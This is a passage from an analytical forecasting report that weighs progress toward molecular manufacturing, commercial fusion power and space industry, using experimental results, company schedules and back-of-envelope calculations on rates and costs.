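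The experiments also illustrate why calculations need to be tested by experiment. Cowie and colleagues report a calculated strength of 5.200 electronvolts for the bond between carbon and the tool's germanium, and 5.139 for the new bond between carbon and silicon. On those figures, the new bond should break slightly more easily, leaving the carbon on the tool. In practice, the germanium bond nearly always broke first. The researchers' simulation of the whole junction does reproduce the transfer of carbon to the silicon.

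The results call for caution because all three papers are preprints from one company, which holds patents on the technology and hopes to sell it. Thanabalasingam, Barrera and colleagues (2026) still listed the hydrogen paper as submitted for peer review when they presented the work at a conference in June. Blue and colleagues keep their underlying data private as company property. The microscope cannot identify a chemical bond directly, so the researchers inferred what they had built by comparing images with simulations. Those inferences look solid for the hydrogen and carbon results, since the same images recurred over many trials and the researchers checked them with fresh tools.

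### From 18 atoms to a factory

A factory would need far lower error rates. At 93.4 percent success per placement, the chance of getting nine in a row right is about 54 percent, and for a hundred in a row it is about one in a thousand. A diamond cube only 10 nanometres wide contains some 176,000 atoms. Placing them in pairs would take about 88,000 operations, so an even chance of a perfect cube would require a failure rate of no more than about one in 127,000. The silicon-removal tool might be that reliable, but 163 successes without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2 percent.

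Correcting mistakes would relax this requirement. Blue and colleagues showed a first example when a tool knocked loose an extra silicon atom and they removed it with another tool. Carbon in the wrong place may be harder to remove, and a machine would have to detect the error without a person checking the image.

The gap in speed is much larger. Snodin notes that an atomic force microscope weighs at least a tenth of a gram. To make its own weight in carbon within three days, it would have to place 2 × 10^16 atoms per second. Even if each tip placed a pair of atoms a million times a second, as Drexler hoped, the instrument would need ten billion tips. CBN's operators use one site at a time and take a new image after every small step.

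They also use each tool molecule for only one transfer. Chemists made those molecules in flasks. Drexler's factory would have to reload its tools constantly, and to copy itself it would have to make new ones. For its products to be cheap, it would also have to work without liquid helium. The experiments at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, are a step toward that, but so far they have only removed silicon.

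Nobody in Ottawa has yet built a moving part. The carbon structures are patterns and short chains anchored to silicon, and the largest removal of atoms left an L-shaped pit about ten atoms in size. On Snodin's scale, this is early work towards the "complex" level and almost no progress towards the "consequential" level.

### Building with proteins and DNA

Drexler has long favoured starting with molecules that assemble themselves in water. In his 2003 letter to Smalley, he proposed using self-assembly to build simple molecular machines, using those to position other molecules, and then building stiffer and more capable machines in stages. Snodin calls this the soft path and finds it more promising than using microscopes. But he guessed in 2022 that most of the money aimed at advanced nanotechnology, some $10 million to $100 million a year, was going to Zyvex and the Canadian Bank Note project.

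Engineers on the soft path would use proteins or DNA as building material outside the cell, whereas most synthetic biologists modify living cells. This would let them make billions of copies of a structure at once in a single test tube.

Protein design has advanced quickly. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer, and in 2025 his laboratory reported enzymes, designed from scratch, that cut a type of chemical bond called an ester. So people can now design the kind of tool that Smalley said an assembler would need. These tools still work in water, however, which was his other objection.

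In DNA origami, short DNA strands fold a long one into a chosen shape, on which engineers can mount other molecules at known positions. In 2018 a team in Munich built a DNA arm on a DNA origami base and used electric fields to swing it between positions within milliseconds. British chemists have made a much smaller molecular arm that picks up a cargo at one end of a platform and puts it down at the other as the acidity of the solution changes. Both devices move a molecule between positions that the designer fixed in advance. But an assembler would have to add parts to a growing product, one after another, in an order that the user chooses.

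The ribosome shows how fast and accurate such a machine can be. In bacteria, it adds up to about 20 amino acids a second and gets perhaps one in several thousand wrong. No artificial device comes close. Snodin wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet used large protein structures to position molecules for assembly. Doing so may be the first step on the soft path, and better enzymes do not achieve it.

The soft path also has a difficult intermediate step, in which DNA and protein structures would have to build the first parts of a machine that works without water. These structures are much less stiff than diamond, so their parts wander more, and they stop working if they dry out or get too hot. Drexler's factory needs to make strong bonds in exact positions and in vast numbers. Engineers on the soft path can already make vast numbers of devices, but the devices are floppy, while those using microscopes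 can make strong bonds exactly where they want them, but only one at a time.

### When it might arrive

Snodin guessed in 2022 that researchers had come perhaps 10 percent of the way to Drexler's goal in 35 years. At that pace, the remaining 90 percent would take 315 years. His median date of 2110, which is conditional on the technology being possible, therefore already assumes that progress will speed up a great deal, partly because of AI.

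Most of his 4 to 5 percent for arrival by 2040 comes from the case in which transformative AI is there first. For that case he multiplied three guesses:

- a 16 percent chance of transformative AI by 2040;
- a 50 percent chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible;
- a 40 percent chance that it would follow before 2040 if both of these held.

Multiplying the three guesses gives about 3 percent, and the remaining 1 to 2 percent covers the chance that nanotechnology arrives without transformative AI. The 3 percent depends mostly on the first guess, the probability of transformative AI by 2040. Someone who put that at 50 percent and kept the other two figures would get 10 percent, and should probably go higher still, because nanotechnology would have more time to follow if AI arrived earlier.

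The economist Robin Hanson was more pessimistic. By Snodin's account, he guessed in 2013 that something like advanced nanotechnology was 100 to 300 years away (2113 to 2313). Enthusiasts have been too optimistic. Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and a collaboration led by Freitas and Merkle once planned to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

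All these forecasts predate the Ottawa experiments. Snodin wrote that atomic manipulation seemed hardly to have improved since IBM's 1989 demonstration, and he thought surprisingly quick progress with scanning probes was perhaps the most likely way for the technology to prove easier than it looked. The new results are a reason to raise the odds that the complex level is possible. They may also be a reason to bring his dates forward, but only a little, because most of the remaining work is in speed, error correction and the design of whole systems, where the experiments have only begun.

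The same results complicate his expectation that outsiders would have years of clear warning. The people behind CBN had been working on the problem since at least 2008 but published their first experimental paper only in August 2025. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) explains that until then they had filed patents instead of submitting to journals. Outsiders could have learned the plan from the patents, but not how well it was working.

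## Fusion power: from net energy to a large share of supply

Fusion, unlike molecular manufacturing, is known to be possible. The Sun runs on it, and laboratories have produced fusion reactions for decades. But nobody has built a fusion machine that makes more electricity than it uses, as The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?* points out. Even if someone built one, a single plant would add very little to the world's energy supply.

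### What a reactor must achieve

Atomic nuclei repel each other and fuse only when they collide very fast, so the fuel must be extremely hot. At these temperatures it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. Deuterium and tritium fuse most easily. Each reaction makes a helium nucleus and a neutron, and the neutron carries four fifths of the energy. The helium stays in the plasma and heats it, while the neutrons escape into the walls, where a power plant would collect their energy as heat.

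Temperature is only one of three requirements. The plasma must also be dense enough for collisions to be frequent, and it must hold its heat for long enough. The British engineer John Lawson worked out how the three fit together in the 1950s. For a plasma to keep itself hot, heating by the helium nuclei must at least match the heat lost:

(n²/4) × ⟨σv⟩ × E ≥ 3nT / τ

Here n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature in units of energy, and τ is the confinement time, meaning the plasma's heat content divided by the rate at which it loses heat. E is the energy of one helium nucleus, and ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature. Rearranging gives a condition on the product of all three quantities:

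nTτ ≥ 12T² / (⟨σv⟩ × E)

The right-hand side is lowest at around 14 kiloelectronvolts (keV), or 160 million °C, where it is about 3 × 10^21 keV-seconds per cubic metre. A plasma that meets the condition has ignited and needs no external heating.

Engineers can reach the required combination of density, temperature and confinement time in very different ways. Magnets can hold a thin plasma for seconds. *Overview of the Helios Design* (2025) describes a power plant with a peak temperature of 20 keV and a confinement time of 1.8 seconds, which would need roughly 10^20 nuclei per cubic metre. Air has about 250,000 times as many molecules in the same volume. Lasers can instead crush a fuel capsule to very high density, and the fuel then burns for less than a billionth of a second before it flies apart.

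We can therefore learn little from a temperature record alone. The Canadian company General Fusion announced a "world first" on 8 October 2026 when its machine passed 1 keV, according to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026). That is about a fourteenth of the ideal temperature. The American company Helion reported 150 million °C, which is hot enough, but its announcement did not include a density or a confinement time (Helion, 2026).

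### Energy gain in the plasma and in the plant

Energy gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy that heats the fuel. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California is the only machine to have exceeded Q = 1. It fires 192 laser beams at a target containing a small fuel capsule. On 5 December 2022, the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) to the target and the fuel released 3.15 MJ, a gain of 1.5, according to OKDIARIO's *California fires the world's largest energy laser at a target*.

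The lasers drew far more than 2.05 MJ from the grid. The website Live in the Future puts the figure at roughly 300 MJ a shot, so the fusion energy was about 1 percent of the electricity used. NIF has no turbine, but one that turned the heat into electricity at 40 percent efficiency would have returned about 1.3 MJ, less than half a percent of the electricity used.

For a laser plant to break even on electricity, the target gain multiplied by the efficiencies of the laser and the turbine must be at least 1. NIF's lasers are about 0.7 percent efficient by these figures, so the target gain would have to be about 370. With a 15 percent efficient laser, it would have to be only 17. For the same laser to use no more than a quarter of the plant's electricity, the gain would have to be 67.

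NIF's best result so far is the shot of 7 April 2025, which released 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light, a gain of 4.1. Part of the improvement comes from the capsule, whose carbon shell contains some tungsten. The old design had sharp boundaries between the tungsten layer and the pure carbon, which could make shell material mix into the fuel, according to iXBT's *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), a Russian report. Researchers changed the tungsten content gradually instead, and two shots with the new design produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the old one. One of the two yielded 8.6 MJ, equal to the record.

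Much of NIF's work has little to do with power plants. In a shot described in Qubit's *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben* (2026), researchers cut windows in the wall around the capsule to let X-rays out, and the shot still yielded 2.4 MJ. They want the X-rays to test how materials in nuclear weapons behave. By October 2025 NIF had achieved ignition ten times in almost three years, whereas a laser power plant would have to achieve it 5 to 20 times a second.

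Magnetic machines waste less energy on heating the fuel. If the heaters deliver half their electricity to the plasma and a turbine converts 40 percent of all the heat that comes out, the plant breaks even on electricity at Q = 4, before counting the magnets, cooling and pumps. A plant that sells power has to produce much more electricity than it uses, and to compete on price it must also be cheap to build and rarely shut down.

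### Company dates and past delays

Most magnetic projects use a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets. The largest is ITER, which China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States are building in France. Its designers intend to get 500 megawatts (MW) of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, for a Q of 10. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected the first plasma in 2016. Between the 2010 and 2024 schedules, the planned start of operation with deuterium and tritium slipped by twelve years, from 2027 to 2039.

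Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which grew out of MIT, hopes to reach the same gain in a much smaller tokamak, SPARC, using new superconducting magnets. The pressure a magnetic field can hold rises with the square of the field, and fusion power rises with the square of the pressure, so fusion power rises with the fourth power of the field. *Overview of the Helios Design* describes a plant with a central field of 6 tesla that would produce 958 MW of fusion power and 390 MW of net electricity. At 7.5 tesla, it would produce 2.3 gigawatts (GW) of fusion power and 1 GW of electricity, but its magnets would be more likely to fail destructively.

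SPARC's main field can reach 12.2 tesla, compared with ITER's 5.3. CFS says on its blog that it designed SPARC for a Q above 10 so that it could fall well short and still pass 1 (Shankland, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, 2026). It had already tested 13 of the main magnets. CFS raised another $1 billion in July (Proctor, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*, 2026). It says it will switch SPARC on in 2027.

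CFS then wants to build a power plant called ARC in Virginia. According to five peer-reviewed papers on its physics, announced by Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026), ARC would make about 1.1 GW of fusion power and supply 400 MW to the grid, starting in the early 2030s. Peer review makes the physics more credible but doesn't confirm the date. The papers also leave some questions to be resolved by experiments on SPARC. Centrum.cz's *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru* reports that CFS wants to start building ARC in 2027, directly after results from SPARC, which leaves little time to change the design if those results are unexpected.

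Helion's schedule is the most ambitious and the hardest to believe. Its machines fire two plasmas at each other and squeeze them with magnets. As the plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field, which drives a current directly, without a steam turbine. In 2023 Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a plant that would be online by 2028 and reach at least 50 MW after a year, according to TRT World's *Microsoft signs energy deal with nuclear fusion company Helion*. Helion now promises only "initial operations" at the plant, Orion, in 2028. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, quotes a Helion executive as ruling out 50 MW that year. By her account, the contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operating by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether the plant must also deliver electricity by then.

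| Project | Milestone | Earlier date | Date in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Deuterium-tritium operation | 2027 | 2039 |
| SPARC | Start of operation | 2025 | 2027 |
| Helion's Polaris prototype | Net electricity | 2024 | Helion has dropped the goal |
| Helion's Orion | 50 MW | 2029 | 2029 or 2030 |

ITER's partners split the manufacture of its parts between them, which slows every decision, so a single company with a smaller machine may well do better. SPARC's two-year delay is small compared with ITER's. Polaris is a worse sign than SPARC's delay, because Helion now describes the machine's purpose as showing that fusion energy can be turned into electricity, and a machine could do that while using far more electricity than it produced.

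Two plasma physicists have challenged Helion's design in papers published this year. Neuhauser reports that Timothée Nicolas found that a reactor like Polaris probably could not make enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Karl Lackner doubted that the fuel nuclei could stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as the design assumes. Helion replies that it recovers electricity more efficiently than older estimates suggest and that its process finishes before the nuclei cool. Nicolas admits he is on the pessimistic side about every fusion company.

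A remark by Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, suggests that the margin for net output is small. In iXBT's *Helion получила $175 млн на полупроводники* (2026), he estimates that power electronics lose about 5 to 10 percent of the electricity passing through them, and that halving this loss could double a plant's output. If so, the output without that improvement is only 2.5 to 5 percent of the electricity circulating in the machine, and a slightly less efficient machine would produce no net electricity. The improved electronics will not be ready for Orion.

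China's main project of this kind is a tokamak called BEST, in Hefei. Assembly was more than half done on 1 October 2026 and should finish by the end of 2027. Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use* expects the world's first demonstration of fusion electricity around 2030. The research plan described in Centrum.cz's *Čínské umělé slunce BEST je smontované z poloviny* is more modest, calling for tritium experiments by the end of 2030 and a Q of at least 1. The cautious case is just over 50 MW of fusion power at a Q of about 1.5, which implies some 33 MW of heating. On the efficiencies assumed above, the heaters would use 67 MW of electricity and a turbine would return about 33 MW, so BEST might demonstrate fusion electricity but would use more power than it generated.

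### What remains unproven

If SPARC succeeds, it would show that a compact tokamak can produce net fusion energy, but not that a plant can make its own fuel. Tritium decays with a half-life of 12.3 years and is very rare in nature. At full power, ARC would burn about 62 kilograms of it a year, while the world's civilian stock is a few tens of kilograms, nearly all of it from heavy-water fission reactors. A fusion plant would therefore have to surround its plasma with a blanket of lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons strike it.

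Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, but some neutrons escape or hit something else, so the blanket needs a material such as beryllium or lead to multiply the neutrons. Nobody has yet run a complete blanket on a working fusion reactor.

Tritium breeding also limits how fast a fleet can grow. Suppose a new plant needs 5 kilograms of tritium to start. If ARC bred 5 percent more than it burned, it could supply another plant in a little under two years, after allowing for decay. With a 2 percent surplus, it would take about five years. Doubling the fleet every two years would therefore require a blanket that produces a surplus of nearly 5 percent. Helion would avoid much of this constraint by using deuterium and helium-3, but that fuel needs higher temperatures, and helium-3 is also rare.

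Neutrons also damage the walls. They knock atoms out of place and leave helium inside the metal, which can make it swell and turn brittle. *Overview of the Helios Design* assumes that a vanadium alloy wall will last 15 years. It may, but no existing facility can test this by exposing large samples to fusion neutrons at the necessary intensity for long enough. If the wall lasts only three years, operators must shut the plant down five times as often to replace it, using robots because the inside will be radioactive.

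Availability is the fraction of a plant's possible output that it delivers over a year. Fission plants in the United States reach about 90 percent. Experimental fusion machines run in short pulses with long gaps between them, so they provide almost no evidence about how often a fusion plant would break down.

### From one plant to a tenth of the world's electricity

The world uses an average of about 3,500 GW of electricity, so 10 percent is about 350 GW. Ten doublings from one 400 MW plant give 1,024 plants with a total capacity of 410 GW, which would supply about 350 GW at 85 percent availability. This takes 20 years if capacity doubles every two years, and 30 if it doubles every three. If ARC started in 2033, fusion would reach 10 percent in 2053 or 2063.

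Solar power and nuclear fission have both made comparable climbs:

- Solar panels supplied an average of roughly 0.35 GW in 2004, slightly less than one ARC. By 2024 they supplied about 240 GW, or 7 percent of the world's electricity. Output doubled about every two years.
- Fission capacity went from about 1 GW in 1960 to 100 GW in the late 1970s, doubling every two and a half to three years. The next tripling took about ten years, and growth then almost stopped. Fission reached a tenth of the world's electricity in the early 1980s, less than thirty years after the first small plant.

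Fusion would therefore have to match solar's pace in the two-year case, and sustain the pace of fission's best years for three decades in the three-year case. Fission is the closer comparison because a fusion plant is a large, complicated building full of radioactive parts, whereas solar panels are identical, made by the million in factories, and can be installed by a crew in days. Fusion may face fewer regulatory obstacles than fission, since the United States treats it more like a particle accelerator than like a fission reactor (Shanahan, 2026, *US company gets approval to build the world's first fusion power plant*).

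Construction time makes the fast case even harder. If a plant takes five years to build and the fleet doubles every two years, between four and five plants must be under construction for every one in operation. At the start, investors would have to order several more plants before they knew whether the first one worked. By the end, builders would have to finish about 250 plants a year, or 100 GW, compared with a little over 30 GW in fission's best years.

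Demand will also grow in the meantime. MindLounge cites an International Energy Agency forecast that electricity use will rise 3.6 percent in 2026 and 3.8 percent in 2027. If that growth continued for 20 years, total use would double, and supplying a tenth of it would require an eleventh doubling of the fleet. Fusion on this scale would stay far below the waste-heat limit, since 350 GW is less than 2 percent of all the energy humans use today.

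With present construction methods, twenty years from the first plant is therefore close to the fastest plausible case, and thirty would still be a success by the energy industry's standards. Both periods start only once there is a working plant that people want to buy. In December 2022, Kimberly Budil, the head of the laboratory that runs NIF, thought a few decades of research and investment could put scientists in a position to build one. Fusion companies have since raised billions of dollars to build one sooner, but none has yet succeeded.

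### Whether fusion would make energy cheap

Fusion electricity could be expensive even though the fuel is plentiful and would be a small part of the cost, because most of the cost would be the plant. The same is true of fission. Uranium fuel costs well under a cent per kilowatt-hour, but two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, with a combined capacity of 2.2 GW, cost more than $30 billion.

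Suppose a fusion plant costs $8,000 per kilowatt of capacity, and its owners repay this over 30 years at 7 percent interest. At 80 percent availability, the construction cost alone comes to 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 50 percent it is nearly 15 cents. To bring the construction cost below 4 cents per kilowatt-hour at 80 percent availability, the plant would have to cost less than about $3,500 per kilowatt, or $1.4 billion for a plant of ARC's size. The owners must also pay for staff, repairs and replacement walls.

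Nobody knows what ARC or its successors will cost. Some reports suggest that BEST will lead to electricity cheaper than coal, but Centrum.cz found no cost estimate in BEST's published research plan. The UK Atomic Energy Authority expects the first fusion plants to be very expensive, with the magnets and the reactor structure among the largest costs.

Costs could fall as companies gain experience, but the choice of comparison affects cost estimates even more than it affects estimates of speed. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of total production. If fusion plants started at $20,000 per kilowatt and followed the same pattern, they would cost about $2,100 per kilowatt after ten doublings. If costs fell by only 5 percent per doubling, they would still be about $12,000. In the United States, later fission reactors cost more than earlier ones.

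Some parts of a fusion plant suit mass production. CFS has ordered more than 10,000 kilometres of superconducting tape from the Japanese company Fujikura, which is expanding its factories, and the price of the tape should fall. Concrete, turbines and cooling systems are mature products with much less room to improve. ARC would need to convert about 1.1 GW of heat into electricity, so even if the reactor were free, its owners would have to pay for most of a conventional power station.

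Fusion would also have to compete with solar panels and batteries, which get cheaper while it develops. Microsoft and other data centre builders may still pay more for steady power from the first plants. But fusion would make energy cheap across the whole economy only after its costs had fallen through most of the ten doublings, near the end of the build-out, in the 2050s or later.

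## Space capabilities: from cheap launch to industry beyond Earth

Space technology is already partly commercial, unlike fusion power and molecular manufacturing. Companies sell launches at published prices, and thousands of satellites run on solar power. Factories on the Moon and settlements that could outlive Earth exist only in papers, most of which assume machines far more capable than any that have flown.

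### The price of reaching orbit

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016; first released in 2013) put the typical price of launching a kilogram to low Earth orbit at $10,000, and reported that SpaceX expected its next rocket to lower this to $1,500–$2,400. SpaceX now advertises its main rocket, the Falcon 9, at a little over $70 million. It carries about 17 tonnes when SpaceX recovers the first stage, so a full launch costs the customer roughly $4,000 a kilogram. SpaceX's own cost is probably much lower.

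SpaceX's Falcon 9 flew about 165 times in 2025. Roughly three quarters of those flights carried Starlink internet satellites, about 16 tonnes per flight, so the company put over 2,000 tonnes into orbit. Everyone else added a few hundred. The world total is around 2,500 tonnes a year, and a single coal train can carry several times that.

Reusing only the first stage can't make launch very cheap. The Chinese company LandSpace says the first stage accounts for about 70 percent of the cost of building its Zhuque-3 rocket, and fuel for only 1 to 3 percent of launch expenses, according to Global Times' *All 9 recovered engines from China's Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests*. A company that reuses only that stage must still spend about 30 percent of the rocket's building cost on new hardware for every flight. Cutting costs much further requires recovering the upper stage too, which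 is harder because it returns from orbit at about 7.8 kilometres a second.

SpaceX built Starship to do this. The rocket first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its fourteenth flight, and released 26 satellites, although one of the upper stage's six engines had shut down during the ascent (Foust 2026, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*). On the next flight, the upper stage completed 14 orbits and returned to Texas on 14 November, where the launch tower's arms caught it for the first time. That flight's booster veered offshore and triggered its self-destruct system, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026).

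SpaceX must now fly the same hardware again, quickly and without much repair. Foust reports that Elon Musk, its chief executive, expects the first reflight of both stages at the end of 2026 or, more likely, early in 2027. NASA's Space Shuttle is a reason for caution. Starting in 1981, it also returned from orbit and flew again, but technicians needed weeks or months to prepare it, and each flight cost more than a billion dollars with all costs counted.

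If Starship carries 100 tonnes, a price of $100 a kilogram brings in $10 million per flight. SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on development, according to The Spokesman-Review's *SpaceX's upgraded Starship V3 completes debut test flight from Texas* (2026). Recovering that over the first 100,000 tonnes, or forty years of launches at the present rate, would add $150 a kilogram. SpaceX can treat the money as already spent, but a competitor starting today would have to recover its own development costs. Very cheap launch therefore requires far more launches as well as better rockets.

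SpaceX's competitors are several years behind. China recovered a first stage for the first time on 10 July 2026, when a net on a ship caught a Long March 10B (Zhang 2026, *Nation nails reusable rocket landing in stunning sea catch*). LandSpace landed a Zhuque-3 on legs in August, and all nine of its engines have since passed tests for another flight. LandSpace aims to launch for less than $3,000 a kilogram, which would only modestly undercut Falcon 9's list price. In the United States, Blue Origin's New Glenn exploded during a ground test in May and destroyed its launch site (KSL, *'The most complicated launch campaign ever'*).

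### Refuelling, the Moon and Mars

Starship reaches orbit with nearly empty tanks, so it can go no further until other ships refill it. The rocket equation shows how much it needs:

m_start / m_end = e^(Δv / v_e)

Here Δv is the total change in speed and v_e is the speed of the exhaust, about 3.7 kilometres a second for Starship. Flying from low Earth orbit to the lunar surface and back up to lunar orbit requires a Δv of about 8 kilometres a second, so the ship must start out 8.7 times as heavy as it ends. If it weighs 130 tonnes at the end, it needs 1,000 tonnes of propellant, or ten tanker flights of 100 tonnes each. Some propellant will also boil away during the tanker flights.

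The number of Starship launches needed to refuel SpaceX's Moon lander is still unknown, and the company plans to refuel it in two different orbits, according to Dinner (2026), in *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*. Spacecraft have transferred ordinary propellants in orbit since 1978, but nobody has moved hundreds of tonnes of supercold methane and oxygen between two ships, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026). Starship has moved only a few tonnes of oxygen between its own tanks. SpaceX expects to try a transfer between ships early in 2027 and an uncrewed Moon landing late that year, according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA: Starship to dock with Orion in Earth orbit*.

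In 2019 the US government set 2024 as the date for returning astronauts to the Moon. NASA now plans to land them in 2028 on Artemis IV, and has turned Artemis III into a rehearsal in Earth orbit in 2027. Each company building a lander has to make only one uncrewed landing before it carries astronauts, which worries NASA's safety panel. One more failed test or late delivery could easily push the landing to 2029 or later. China aims to land astronauts by 2030.

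Forecasts for Mars have been worse. In 2016 Musk hoped to send people there in 2024. In 2019 he said Starship would reach orbit within six months, but it took seven years. Ships can leave for Mars efficiently only about every 26 months, and the late 2026 opportunity comes before anyone has refuelled a Starship in orbit. The next ones are around the end of 2028 and early 2031. If an uncrewed ship goes first and lands safely, people could leave in 2031, but that schedule allows for no failures.

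### Power from orbit

A solar power satellite would turn sunlight into electricity, the electricity into microwaves, and the microwaves back into electricity on the ground. Each conversion loses some power. With efficiencies typical of design studies, a square metre of collector would do roughly this:

| Step | Efficiency | Watts left |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaches the collector | | 1,370 |
| Solar cells make electricity | 30% | 411 |
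| Transmitter makes microwaves | 75% | 308 |
| Beam crosses the atmosphere and hits the receiver | 88% | 271 |
| Receiver makes electricity | 82% | 222 |
| Equipment feeds it to the grid | 95% | 211 |

About half the electricity generated in orbit would reach the grid. Even so, an orbiting collector would supply five times as much per square metre as a panel in the Arizona desert, which delivers about 40 watts per square metre on average. A computer in orbit avoids the losses from sending power to the ground, which is part of the appeal of orbital data centres.

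A power satellite has to be big from the start because microwaves spread out. For a beam of wavelength λ travelling a distance d, the diameters of the transmitter and receiver must satisfy roughly:

D_t × D_r ≈ 2.44 × λ × d

A transmitter 1 kilometre across in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, needs a receiver nearly 11 kilometres across if it transmits at a wavelength of 12 centimetres. Lasers have much shorter wavelengths and could use far smaller equipment, but clouds block them.

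The physics of beaming power is well established. In 1975, engineers in California sent more than 30 kilowatts across 1.5 kilometres by microwave, and the receiver converted over 80 percent of the energy that reached it into electricity. In 2023, Caltech researchers put a small transmitter in orbit, used it to light two LEDs inside the spacecraft and detected a faint signal from it on the roof of their laboratory. In 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA sent 800 watts by laser between two points on the ground 8.6 kilometres apart. None of these experiments delivered useful power from orbit to Earth. The natural next test would deliver a few kilowatts from orbit.

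For space-based solar power, cost is a much bigger problem than efficiency. In a 2024 study, NASA analysts estimated that two designs for the 2050s would produce electricity at 61 cents and $1.59 a kilowatt-hour, about 12 to 80 times the cost of clean alternatives on the ground. The estimates fell to between 3 and 8 cents only when the analysts assumed cheaper launch, longer-lasting hardware and cheaper manufacturing together.

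If a solar power satellite weighs 5 kilograms for every kilowatt it delivers, a one-gigawatt satellite weighs 5,000 tonnes, as much as the world now launches in two years. Launching it to low orbit would cost $20 billion at $4,000 a kilogram, or $500 million at $100 a kilogram. Supplying a tenth of the world's electricity would take 1.75 million tonnes of satellites, or 700 years of launches at the present rate, so some designers want to build them from lunar material. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) describes a proposal by Justin Lewis-Weber for a lunar factory that would copy itself, make solar power equipment and send it into Earth orbit with an electric launcher.

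### Growing an industry on the Moon

Launching a whole industry would cost too much, so Metzger and colleagues propose building one up in stages on the Moon, an approach called bootstrapping. A small set of machines makes most of a second set from lunar soil, the second makes a third, and Earth sends only the parts they can't yet make. NASA's best-known earlier design, from 1980, started with a 100-tonne factory. The first set of machines in Metzger's plan weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar cell maker, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and power equipment. Together they would turn 20 kilograms of soil an hour into 4 kilograms of parts.

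The industry then goes through six generations, which Metzger and colleagues space two years apart in their main cases:

1. The first machines build a cruder set from poor alloys, which has to be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same work.
2. The second generation adds plastics, rubber and more metals, and imports its electronics ready-made.
3. The third makes 90 percent of its electronics by mass but still imports the chips.
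4. The fourth builds clean laboratories and lithography machines, which print circuits on chips.
5. The fifth makes its own chips and starts building ships for the asteroid belt.
6. The sixth makes everything it needs.

At full speed, a total of 41 tonnes landed from Earth leads to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots in the sixth generation. At half speed, only 12 tonnes landed from Earth leads to 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots, which could then grow without help.

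The first set could print its own weight in a little under four months, running 70 percent of the time. Because the copies are 2.5 times as heavy, making one takes about nine months. That is still a very fast doubling time, though nearly a hundred times longer than the three days of consequential molecular manufacturing. Metzger and colleagues expected later growth of about threefold a year, enough to overtake US energy use about 11 years after the fifth generation. They also saw a security risk, since the first country to own such an industry might keep its lead indefinitely. At that growth rate, a country with a two-year head start would have nine times the capacity of the next.

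Such growth is possible only if the industry makes nearly all its own parts, a property called closure. If 40,000 tonnes of equipment on the Moon tripled in a year and 1 percent of the new mass had to come from Earth, rockets would have to deliver 800 tonnes. Landing a kilogram on the Moon takes about 4 kilograms in low Earth orbit, so they would have to lift 3,200 tonnes to that orbit, more than they now lift in a year for all purposes. The next year they would have to lift three times as much.

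The seed would be cheap to launch. Getting the full 41 tonnes to the Moon requires putting about 164 tonnes in low Earth orbit, which costs about $660 million at today's price, although the landers would add to this. Launch cost therefore no longer holds the idea back. Metzger and colleagues left out the costs of developing the machines and paying people on Earth to operate them, which would probably be much larger than the launch cost.

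Metzger and colleagues also make optimistic assumptions about the machines. They assumed printers that make half a kilogram an hour, when commercial ones made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At the slower speeds, one generation could take up to ten years. Operators on Earth would guide the first robots despite a delay of 2.5 seconds, but the robots would have to work increasingly on their own. They took their forecasts of robot ability from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to learn like a mouse by 2030, understand their surroundings like a monkey by 2040 and reason like a person by 2050. They write that work on the Moon needs only mouse-level robots, but in their own list of generations, the sixth has monkey-like robots with nearly full autonomy.

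AI software is well ahead of Moravec's schedule in abstract reasoning, but robots with reliable hands are rarer. Nobody has demonstrated a robot that can diagnose and repair an unfamiliar refinery without help, let alone build a chip factory. The most advanced lithography machines weigh over 150 tonnes and depend on thousands of suppliers. Chips made on the Moon would be easier to produce because they could be much cruder, but the robots would still have to make pure chemicals, precise lenses and the tools to test them.

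Sources disagree even on whether the Moon has every element that industry needs. Metzger and colleagues say it does, while *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) says asteroid material is also needed. There is very little practical experience of using space resources. A NASA experiment on Mars made 122 grams of oxygen from the atmosphere between 2021 and 2023, and China plans to try making bricks from lunar soil around the end of the decade. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that establishing a self-supporting industry would take several decades, even assuming rapid progress in robotics on Earth.

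### What a self-sufficient settlement needs

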